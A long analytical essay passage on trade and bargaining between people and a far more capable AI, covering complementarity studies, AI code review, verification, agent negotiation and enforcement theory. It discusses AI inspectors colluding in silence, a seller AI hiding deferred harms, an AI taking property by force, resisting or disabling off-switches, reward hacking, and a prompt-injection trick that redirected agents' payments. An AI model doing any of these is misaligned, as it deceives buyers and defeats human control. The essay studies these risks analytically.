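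The evidence is also old by the standards of AI, and not entirely consistent. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback of this kind, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this.

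If feedback does help, many of the experiments underestimate what trained people can contribute, because the typical one lasted a single session of about 30 cases. But training is also part of the overhead, and somebody has to know the right answers to provide it.

A more recent experiment found almost no benefit from adding people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions tested knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. A system that switched to the human answer when the AI seemed unsure scored 69.3%, but the study was too small to rule out chance as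 the reason for this gain.

One reason was that people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the other was that the AI's confidence gave little indication of which questions those were. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not do significantly better on the questions the AI had got wrong. All the participants were lay people, and experts might have added more, especially on the science questions.

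*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who sees some of the same evidence as the AI but treats its advice as independent, and so counts that evidence twice. When the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make the human-AI team less accurate in this model. The paper's data place OpenAI's GPT-4o in the range where the AI alone is more accurate than the team. A perfectly rational person would never make the team worse in the model, so the loss comes from how people use the advice, not from having nothing to contribute.

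People may also stop paying attention. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Bastani and Cachon showing that it gets harder to pay people to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more reliable. Someone who finds an error once in 10,000 cases has little reason to look closely at the next case. An AI that hired people as checkers would have to spend some effort making sure they were checking.

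### Human reviewers in software companies

Software companies already have to decide how much human work to keep in a process that AI has made much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for a doubling of output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

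Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their level in early 2025, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company handled the gap largely by reducing human review of each change. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable ones without the label.

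The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that the missing human reviews would have caught few serious faults, though He and colleagues warn that reversals don't capture every defect or the long-term problems that untidy code causes.

People were still useful. Together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled, because there were so many more to review. We would expect this from Smith's argument while human attention is still valuable. But people contributed less to each change, and the company found it easier to work around its reviewers than to speed them up.

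By a rough estimate, a careful human review can cost more than the AI that wrote the code. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, and the average developer produced 44 pull requests, so the tool cost about $19 per pull request. A reviewer paid at a cost to the company of $60 an hour costs that much for 19 minutes of work.

The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it, but reviews have become scarcer elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated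 pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

In all these cases, people or their companies decided how much human review to use. An AI might not share some of their reasons for keeping some human review, such as legal responsibility and wanting to understand their own product. People may also have dropped worthwhile reviews because they were in a hurry.

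### How to measure overhead

None of these studies measures how much of an AI's capacity goes into using a person. A direct test would give successive generations of models the same jobs and let each model do a job itself or hand it to a person. Researchers would record the computing power the model used in each case, including any used for instructions, checks and repairing mistakes. They could then divide the computing power used in handing a job to a person by the computing power used in doing it alone, and compare that ratio across generations.

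In the designs-and-repairs example, trade continues as long as this ratio is below 0.9 (32.4 divided by 36). The limit is the same however fast the AI becomes, provided it improves equally at both jobs. If the ratio stayed level or fell as models improved, overhead alone would probably not end trade. If it kept rising, people could estimate when each kind of work would stop being worth buying.

The test would have to run long enough for people to learn the job, since the first repair takes the most explaining. Some trials should use a cheap model as the supervisor, because a powerful AI would probably use one too. The jobs must be ones that AI can already do well alone, such as programming or translation. When an agent hires someone on RentAHuman to visit a building, it can't go there itself, so the cost of hiring can't be compared with the cost of the agent doing the job alone.

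## Whether people could tell what a more capable AI had delivered

In the designs-and-repairs example, a person receives four designs as payment for a repair and has to judge whether they are any good. The AI knows far more about designs than the person does. If people can't tell sound designs from faulty ones, they may stop accepting designs as payment, and trade could end even though the AI can easily cover the overhead of hiring them.

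### A market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 article about used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. Sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Suppose a sound product is worth 10 to a buyer and costs the seller 6 to make, while a faulty one is worth 0 and costs 1. If the buyer thinks 80% of products are sound, a product is worth 8 on average, and a price between 6 and 8 suits both sides. At 60%, the average value falls to 6, the cost of making a sound product. Below that, the buyer won't pay enough to cover this cost, so honest sellers leave the market. Only faulty products remain, and trade stops once buyers realise this. The two sides then lose the gain of 4 they would have shared on each sound product.

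Lower production costs let buyers accept a greater risk that a product is faulty. If a sound product cost an AI 0.6 to make, a buyer would pay that price for one with only a 6% chance of being sound. But a low price does little to make up for a lack of trust when a faulty product could do serious damage. If that damage would cost the buyer 90, the buyer must be 96% sure of a product that costs 6 to make, and still more than 90% sure of one that costs 0.6.

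People who buy a lemon usually find out after driving it for a while, but buyers have to take the quality of some goods on trust even after using them. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence goods. If a mechanic replaces a part that was working, the car runs well afterwards and the owner can't tell that the work was unnecessary. The lawyer in Thompson's example, who knows less about cars than the mechanic, can't judge the bill. People buying from a far more capable AI would be in the lawyer's position with almost anything complicated.

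### What a contract leaves out

Buyers can try to protect themselves with a contract that defines a sound product. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this never fully works. A complete contract would state what each side must do, and what it gets, in every possible circumstance. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and a court can't enforce a term if it can't find out whether the seller met it. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas for delivery next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

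Law and custom fill many of these gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She expects to lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

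Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about AI whose goals people design, and they hoped developers could build AI that looks to human norms as the worker does. An AI that sold goods on its own account might understand that the buyer cares about the vase, but it would still need a reason to go around it.

A far more capable AI might also notice gaps in a contract that the buyer had missed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on people who know about a problem that a contract doesn't cover and say nothing, because raising it would give away valuable information. Companies hire lawyers to spot such omissions, but a human lawyer would probably miss many that the AI could see.

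Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit how much the economy gains from AI. Their model gives the cost of checking a piece of work as

*C* = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is what an expert charges, *t* is the time until the outcome of the work is known, and *S* is the expert's experience. A faulty line of code may be discovered in milliseconds, and a bad investment only after years. The cost of checking rises with the delay even if the expert needs just an hour to read the documents, because the expert is responsible for the outcome until it is known. More experience helps the expert anticipate the outcome, but if fees rise faster than experience, hiring a more experienced expert makes checking more expensive.

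More computing power makes AI's work cheaper but doesn't reduce any of these three terms. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. They predict a lemons market for AI labour in that gap, with careful suppliers losing customers to cheap, unchecked ones. Good checkers could also become scarcer, since experts learn by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

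The formula is an assumption rather than an estimate from data, and it applies only to checking by people. Its most useful feature is the delay, which varies enormously between products.

### From proofs to advice

Computer-checked proofs are among the easiest things for a buyer to verify. Mathematicians write them in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this relieves a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify everything. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that the checker, a small program, rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if an AI makes things up along the way.

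*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. Reading the proof's 13 million lines at one a second would take five months without a break. Mathematicians needed months to verify the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's original proof. A buyer can leave the computer-checked proof to the checker and read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on.

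Mathematical proofs take far more work to check when they come without proof code. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code. For the other 400 or so, mathematicians have to follow the argument themselves or wait for someone to formalise it. More errors may remain, because a day is long enough to find only the most obvious mistakes.

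Proofs can also cover software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude, a large language model (LLM), proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a model of one type of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

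An image library could pass this test and still display the wrong picture. A proof shows that a statement is true, but the buyer has to know whether it is the statement they needed. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line. Nobody knows how to write a complete statement of what makes software safe to run a power station, and a proof would not cover anything the statement left out.

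Medicines take longer to check, but buyers don't need to understand how they work. Doctors can give a drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. This makes it easier than it sounds to judge Salib's example of a bargain, in which an AI cures a type of cancer in return for computing time. But a trial shows only the effects that appear in the people and the period it covers. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Thalidomide's harm was accidental, and ordinary trials are designed to find accidental faults. A seller that knew how long the trial would last might be able to design a drug that did its damage afterwards.

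People may never be able to check strategic advice. If a government follows an AI's advice on avoiding a war and no war comes, it can't find out what would have happened without the advice. Catalini and colleagues warn that such work is easy to fake, because good quarterly figures or a persuasive argument can hide a failure for years. Advice about AI itself, such as how much power to give it, is probably the worst case, because the adviser has a stake in the answer and people may be unable to reverse a mistake.

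An honest AI would have reason to make its products easy to check. The sound product in the example creates a gain of 4, so the seller could spend almost that much proving that it is sound and the deal would still be worthwhile. As AI makes proofs cheaper, people should be able to buy more things safely, but only where somebody can state precisely what the product has to do.

### When one side has the better negotiator

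People could also have AI agents buy for them. Researchers have tested this mostly with ordinary goods, and have learned more about who gets the better price than about hidden faults.

The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a $100 budget then did all the bargaining without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees actually exchanged goods in only one version, an all-Opus market that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

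Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to another Opus agent, though these averages may partly reflect different items.

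The employees hardly noticed a difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the outcomes of all four markets side by side, which real customers never do. Still, they were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, and people might look harder at a deal for a house. Opus may also have picked better deals to pursue, in which case the estimates overstate its bargaining skill.

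In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases, with nine models bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property with real list prices. To measure the effect of a mismatch, they paired a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones and compared the results with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself. Weak buyers paid 1–2% more, and weak sellers received 7–14% less. The comparison rests on only 39 cases that every pair completed, and all the models are now old.

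Weak buyers probably lost so little because they knew the list price. A drug or design that only one AI could make would have no list price, so buyers would have much less information for judging its price. Some of the weaker models made expensive mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, and several models revealed a generous budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

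*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) describes an early experiment in which a better model could take nearly the whole gain from a trade. The product cost the seller $40 and was worth $60 to the buyer. GPT-4 bought it for an average of $41, keeping $19 of the $20 gain.

More recent results are less one-sided. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates supply chains and finds that a buyer with a more capable model doesn't necessarily get more, and that better models tend to reach more balanced deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 kept 44% to 50% of the gains as a buyer, whether the items were cheap or expensive. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between a model's size and its results.

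This is only mildly reassuring. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models barely change their tactics when told which side has the stronger position, so a balanced deal may just mean that the stronger side didn't press its advantage. An AI pursuing its own goals might press it. *MERIT Feedback* found that buyers did worse against a monopoly whichever model represented them. People who needed something that only one AI could make would face a monopoly, and a better negotiator might not help them much.

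Agents must also choose whom to buy from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for Mexican meals and building work from up to 300 businesses run by other AI agents. Some models came close to the best possible result when given the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Longer lists of search results made their choices worse still. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

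Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Fake awards and invented reviews won extra sales from the weaker models, and hidden instructions in the text often got those models to send all their payments to the business that used them. The strongest models mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. But the researchers wrote these tricks in advance, whereas a more capable seller could study a particular buyer and adapt. Buyers in this market also never dealt with the same seller repeatedly or learned from a bad purchase.

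### Reputation, warranties and payment by results

Ordinary markets have ways to keep sellers honest when buyers can't judge the goods. Suppose the product in the lemons example sells for 8. The seller makes 2 on a sound one and 7 on a faulty one, so it gains an extra 5 each time it passes off a faulty product as sound.

Reputation can outweigh that. If every fault comes to light and the seller then loses all its customers, expecting three more honest sales, worth 6 in total, is enough to keep it honest. If only one fault in ten comes to light, the seller must expect more than 25 further sales. If faults never come to light, no number of future sales is enough, so reputation protects people who buy used cars much better than people who buy credence goods. The employees in Project Deal who got worse prices would have had no complaint to post in a review.

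An AI could also escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. Or it could earn a good one by selling proofs and other things people can check, and then cheat on things they can't check.

A warranty gives the seller a more direct reason to be honest, and it costs an honest seller nothing. If the seller gains 5 by cheating, a promise to pay the buyer 10 for a faulty product makes cheating unprofitable only if more than half of all faults come to light before the warranty expires. If one in ten does, the payout has to exceed 50. A payout that large would tempt buyers to make false claims, and somebody would have to settle the disputes and make the AI pay. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by insuring the results of their AI agents. This could work for common failures, but insurers need past cases to set a premium, and there may be none for a rare disaster.

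Buyers could instead pay only when they see results, provided that the AI trusts them to pay afterwards. This suits a cancer drug, because buyers can check whether patients live longer. It works badly when buyers can measure only part of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. They also mention an AI that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

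The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom recommended weaker rewards for people in such cases. A school can pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that they don't neglect skills the tests miss. But this works only if teachers put in some effort without a bonus. An AI that cared nothing about the buyer might take the fixed fee and do as little as it could get away with.

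### Rival AIs as inspectors

If another AI can find a fault and show it to people, they only need to confirm it. A wrong sign in a long proof may take weeks to spot but only minutes to confirm once someone has pointed to the line. Buyers could therefore pay rival AIs for every fault they demonstrate.

In the example, a seller with a faulty product would lose a sale worth 8 if an inspector exposed it, so it would pay up to 8 for the inspector's silence. A single inspector would need a reward of more than 8 to turn the bribe down. With three inspectors, a reward of 3 each is enough, because bribing all three would cost the seller at least 9, which is more than the sale is worth. The buyer would rarely have to pay these rewards, since a seller that expected to be caught would have no reason to offer faulty goods.

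This calculation assumes that the inspectors act independently and can only be bought with money. AIs that regularly inspected each other's products could agree, without any payment, to keep quiet about each other's faults. Copies of the same model might do so without discussing it, because each could predict what the others would do. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate well enough to rob people together. If that is right, they would probably also struggle to keep such an agreement, especially when any one of them could collect a reward by breaking it. But this kind of collusion requires only silence, which is much easier to coordinate than seizing property.

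Even an honest AI inspector can miss the same faults as the seller. Catalini and colleagues warn that when AIs share blind spots, using one to check another gives people more confidence without making them safer. Inspectors from different developers would help, unless those developers trained them in similar ways. A less capable inspector may be easier to trust, but it is more likely to miss a fault that the seller has hidden on purpose.

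Inspectors are also less useful when they can't demonstrate a fault. An inspector can show a buyer the input that makes a program fail, but a rival AI inspecting strategic advice can offer only another argument, and the buyer may follow whichever is more persuasive. People could try to inspect the seller's reasoning instead, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

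The simplest protection is for people to insist on payment in things they can judge for themselves. Someone who repairs an AI's machines could ask for electricity, grain or copper instead of designs. A far more capable AI could presumably supply these with little effort, so both sides could still gain. But people would have to do without some of the inventions and medicines that make trade with such an AI most attractive.

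## Who would enforce a bargain with a stronger party

Someone who takes payment in copper or grain can judge what they have received, but they still have to hold on to it. A court can help only if it is stronger than whoever might take the goods back. There may be no court stronger than a far more capable AI, in which case its deals with people would last only as long as the AI had its own reasons to keep them.

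### Why the powerful cannot bind themselves

According to the political Coase theorem, people who can bargain without transaction costs should agree on efficient policies whoever holds power. Suppose a dictator's monopolies earn the dictator $2 billion a year and cost everyone else $10 billion. Both sides would gain if the citizens paid the dictator $5 billion a year to abolish the monopolies, but dictators seldom make such deals.

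In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that deals to pay a dictator to end monopolies fail because no one can enforce them. If the dictator stays in power, they can take the money and bring the monopolies back. If the dictator steps down to make the promise believable, the new rulers can stop paying. Courts can't help, because whoever holds power can overrule them.

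An AI strong enough to rob people would be in the dictator's position. It might sincerely want a lasting deal and stand to lose a lot without one, but it would still have the power it had promised not to use.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that groups did better when their members had more ways to commit themselves, even if some members had more ways than others and even if committing meant handing over political power. But an experimenter can make a commitment binding, and nobody could do that for an AI stronger than every government.

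### A world where the strong take first

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society without any enforcement. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and anyone can take whatever they like from a weaker person without any loss to themselves. When the inhabitants want houses, the strongest gets their favourite, the second strongest gets their favourite of the rest, and so on down to the weakest.

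The outcome is efficient in the economists' sense that nobody can get a house they like better without pushing someone else into a worse one. A market can produce the same result. If merchants with different amounts of gold buy the houses from an owner who wants only gold, the richest chooses first, as the strongest did in the jungle. Rubinstein, who presents the model as the first lecture at a "University of the Jungle", wants students to notice how little they can learn about an outcome's fairness from its efficiency.

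Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the strongest agent in their jungle would take everything if there were no limit on how much it could consume. They defend the limit by noting that people can eat only so much food, but agree that people's desire for wealth may have no limit. An AI that can always use another chip or another field would be closer to the second case. In the jungle, it would leave people only what it had no use for or, on another reading of the limit that Piccione and Rubinstein mention, what it could not guard.

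The model also leaves out the cost of taking things and the output lost when producers expect robbery. Even if those are ignored, Piccione warns, the outcome may be inefficient once the strong decide how to produce what they want. An AI that is equally happy to put its solar panels on desert or farmland might choose the farmland. People would gladly pay it a little to use the desert, but they would need to know that it wouldn't take the payment and build on the farmland anyway.

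### Deals that need no court

Some deals survive without a court because each side gains more by keeping them than by breaking them. Economists call these self-enforcing agreements.

Consider again the AI that buys a repair for four designs, and suppose the person does the work first. Making the designs would take the AI 14.4 seconds, so it saves that much by not paying. But if the person then refuses to work for it again, the AI also loses the 21.6 seconds it would have saved on each later repair. Let *d* be the chance, after each repair, that the AI will want another. It can then expect *d*/(1 − *d*) more repairs, and it does better to pay if

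21.6 × *d*/(1 − *d*) > 14.4

This holds whenever *d* is above 0.4, so the AI would keep its side of the bargain even if it thought it slightly more likely than not that it would never need the person again. An AI ten times faster at both jobs has the same threshold, because both times shrink tenfold. If each repair also takes 10 seconds of overhead, the threshold rises to about 0.55. The threshold is also higher for an impatient AI.

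The threat of refusing to work for an AI that cheats can enforce a bargain only if people are able to refuse. If the AI can force them to work, it loses nothing by cheating. It also loses nothing if it can hire a stranger who hasn't heard about the cheating, so people would have to warn each other and refuse together.

Self-enforcement protects wages much better than it protects property. If *d* is 0.99, the AI expects 99 more repairs, which will save it about 36 minutes in all. It would pay for every repair unless the person owned something worth more than 36 minutes of its time, and it could take that thing without losing anything except the future repairs. Salib and Goldstein's model has the same structure, but the gain from an attack is much larger, so trade needs 1,667 rounds to outweigh it.

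Salib and Goldstein discuss how countries trade without a world government and how neighbours often settle quarrels without going to law. International relations realists hold that states obey international law only as far as they wish to. Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law* argues that people in close-knit communities rely on informal norms and reputation instead of courts. Salib's doubts about reputation among strangers apply here. Neighbours can also make each other's lives miserable, whereas it is not obvious what people could do to a far more capable AI beyond refusing to work for it.

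### Fighting harder from a weaker position

One answer is the weaker party itself, because weak parties often fight harder than strong ones. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, and their fighting efforts determine how they split the combined output. The weaker side gives up little by producing less, because most of what it could win is the other side's output, while the stronger side has much more production to lose.

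A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people have 1 unit of resources and an AI has 99, and each side's share of the output is proportional to its fighting effort. People put their whole unit into fighting. The AI does best by putting in 9 units, because putting in more would lose it more output than it gained. The AI's other 90 units go into production, and people get a tenth of the output, or 9 units, which is nine times what they could have produced alone.

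The result depends on a unit of effort being about equally effective on both sides. If each of the AI's units is as effective as a hundred of people's, the AI needs to spend slightly less than 1 unit on fighting, and people end up with slightly less than the 1 unit they started with. If each is as effective as ten thousand, people end up with about a tenth of a unit. Hirshleifer found that the paradox disappears when superior force is decisive enough. The paradox therefore gives people more reason for hope against an AI that is rich than against one that is much better at fighting.

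### How small a peaceful share can be

People need not actually fight to benefit from being able to. What each side could expect from a war sets the terms it will accept for peace. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability *p*, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a share *c* of all resources. By fighting, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *c*) of the original total and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Neither side will settle for less than that, so people's share of any peaceful deal must lie between

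(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) and 1 − *p*(1 − *c*)

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least people would accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |

The first row is Salib and Goldstein's example. They do not work out the range for a lopsided war, so the other two rows, added here, illustrate it using the same formula.

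The gap between the last two columns always equals the share that war would destroy. So as long as war would destroy something, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, however strong the AI is. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay about conflict between states, likewise observes that even a country almost certain to win would rather settle than fight if the settlement reflected its advantage. But as *p* approaches 1 and *c* approaches 0, people's share of such a settlement with an AI approaches zero.

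People could still live comfortably on a 1% share if AI made the total a hundred times larger, since they would then have as much as the whole world has now. If the total stayed the same, most of them could not survive on it.

People might get less than the minimum acceptable share shown in the table. The formula assumes that a 1% chance of winning everything is worth the same as 1% for certain. Most people would much prefer the certain 1%, especially if losing meant death, and an AI that knew this could offer them less. It could also insist on the low end of the range. In the third row, a more destructive war raises the most that people could get but slightly lowers the least they would accept, so it helps them only if they can bargain for some of what is saved by avoiding war.

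In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), written without Salib, Goldstein applies this bargaining model only to AIs of roughly human power. He argues that it does not apply to dramatically stronger AIs, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens.

Rational parties may fight even when a deal exists that both would prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises two main reasons, which the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995. Each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, and neither may be able to commit to the deal.

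Disagreement about who would win is more likely to prevent a deal when war would destroy little. Suppose war would destroy 20% of resources and the winner would take the rest. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 72% of the total. If people think the AI has only a 50% chance, they will demand at least 40%. These demands exceed 100%, so there is no deal. In general, if war would destroy a share *c* of resources, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of the AI's chances differ by no more than *c*/(1 − *c*). That is 25 percentage points when war would destroy 20%, but only about one point when it would destroy 1%.

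Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree widely about each side's chance of winning a war. They have no past war with each other to learn from, nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from benchmark scores, and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. People may also underestimate AIs because they are used to giving them orders.

### When one side is getting stronger

Fearon's second reason could lead to war even if both sides agreed on the odds. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause such a war. The side losing power expects worse terms later, and the side gaining power can't credibly promise to keep offering today's terms.

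Suppose people and an AI have to divide 100 units of resources now and another 100 in each of the next two decades. Today each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of all resources, including future ones. By the next decade, the AI would have a 99% chance of winning, and a war would destroy only 1%.

If people fight now, they have an even chance of getting 240 units, worth 120 on average. If they wait, the AI could offer them all 100 of today's units, but it would concede at most about 4 of the 200 units still to come. Peace would therefore give them at most about 104, so they do better to fight, even though an equal split every decade would give each side 150. The AI would be willing to promise that split now, but in ten years it would have no reason to keep to it.

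If there were only one later decade, the AI could still secure peace by handing over today's 100, since fighting would be worth 80 to people. The problem is so hard to solve because the AI's advantage would last much longer than the period in which it can still make such an offer.

Growth could also make the deal worth accepting. Suppose AI would make each later total more than about five times as large, and people would lose this growth if they fought and won. Even 2% of those larger totals would then bring their expected income above 120. But people would need to be fairly sure of the growth before they gave up their best chance of winning.

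Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow quickly. More computing power and data make models predictably better, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up the research that improves them. He notes that, according to Fearon, rational parties can still reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are probably the most dangerous.

Some compromises would themselves shift power. Goldstein discusses an AI that wants to improve itself and people who want it to have an off-switch. Letting it improve a little would make it a little stronger in the next negotiation, and an off-switch would make it weaker. He compares this to the Golan Heights, which are hard to bargain over because whoever holds the high ground can then demand more.

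### Hostages and deposits

Without a court, one side can still make a promise believable by giving the other something it would forfeit by breaking its word. Between enemies, this is often the safety of their own people, and each side spares the other's cities so that the other will spare its own. Goldstein doubts that this would carry over to AIs, which may have no civilians or cities, and whose data centres may be in human cities. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list for acts of war. Applied to AI, the list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers, which people would destroy if the AI attacked the city. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have land to lose.

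If people destroyed a cluster, an AI with copies elsewhere would lose hardware but survive. Threatening to destroy the cluster could still work if chips were the AI's scarcest resource.

An AI could also leave a deposit, such as computer chips in a warehouse guarded by people, that it would forfeit if it broke a deal. If breaking the deal would gain it 100, the deposit has to be worth more than 100. But if the AI has an even chance of taking the chips back by force, the deposit has to be worth more than 200, and if it has a 99% chance, more than 10,000. Deposits therefore work worst with the AIs most able to take them back, which are also the ones people most need to bind. The AI must also trust people not to keep the chips on a false pretext, since neither side has a court to appeal to.

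The simplest deposit is payment in advance. If the AI hands over the four designs before the repair, it can't cheat the person by refusing to pay. The risk then falls on the AI, which is better able to punish cheating. The AI also can't easily take back a design or a vaccine formula that people have already copied. People find copper and grain easier to judge, but the AI could take those back.

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents from several developers got into the computer systems of outside companies, which suggests that a password may not be enough to protect a deposit from an AI. The incidents provide very little evidence about whether an AI would honour a bargain, because the agents had made no agreement with those companies. They were working on tasks the testers had set, and some had been told that everything around them was simulated.

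### Threats to destroy, and off-switches

People could also make conquest less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein describe a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, named after the Soviet "Dead Hand", which could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders were dead. They argue that it would do less harm to the people using it than most scorched-earth tactics. Burning crops starves the people who burn them, but most ordinary computing doesn't need the most advanced chips. Making the system automatic would also address doubts about whether people would carry out the threat after losing.

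They add that an off-switch doesn't have to be perfect to deter an attack. Judging by the bargaining range, even a poor one might be more useful than a threat to destroy things. The AI that would win 99% of wars at a cost of 1% would win only about 89% if people had an off-switch with a 10% chance of working, and people's share of a peaceful deal would rise from 1–2% to 11–12%. The off-switch raises both ends of the range, while the threat of destruction raises only the top, so people would gain from the off-switch even if the AI could insist on its lowest offer.

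Both devices face the problem that Goldstein raises about off-switches. Building either device makes the AI weaker, so an AI that is already strong has a reason to prevent its construction, or to attack before it is ready. People could install the devices much more easily before an AI was able to resist. They would then have to keep the devices working, while the AI might spend years looking for a way to disable them. The AI might also stockpile chips until losing the factories no longer mattered. An automatic system could also go off by mistake.

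### Limits on how strong an AI can become

A limit on AI's growth would address the commitment problem more directly. In the three-decade example, if each side kept an even chance of winning a war, and war still destroyed a fifth of the units being divided, people could expect at least 40 units from each division, and neither side would have a reason to fight early.

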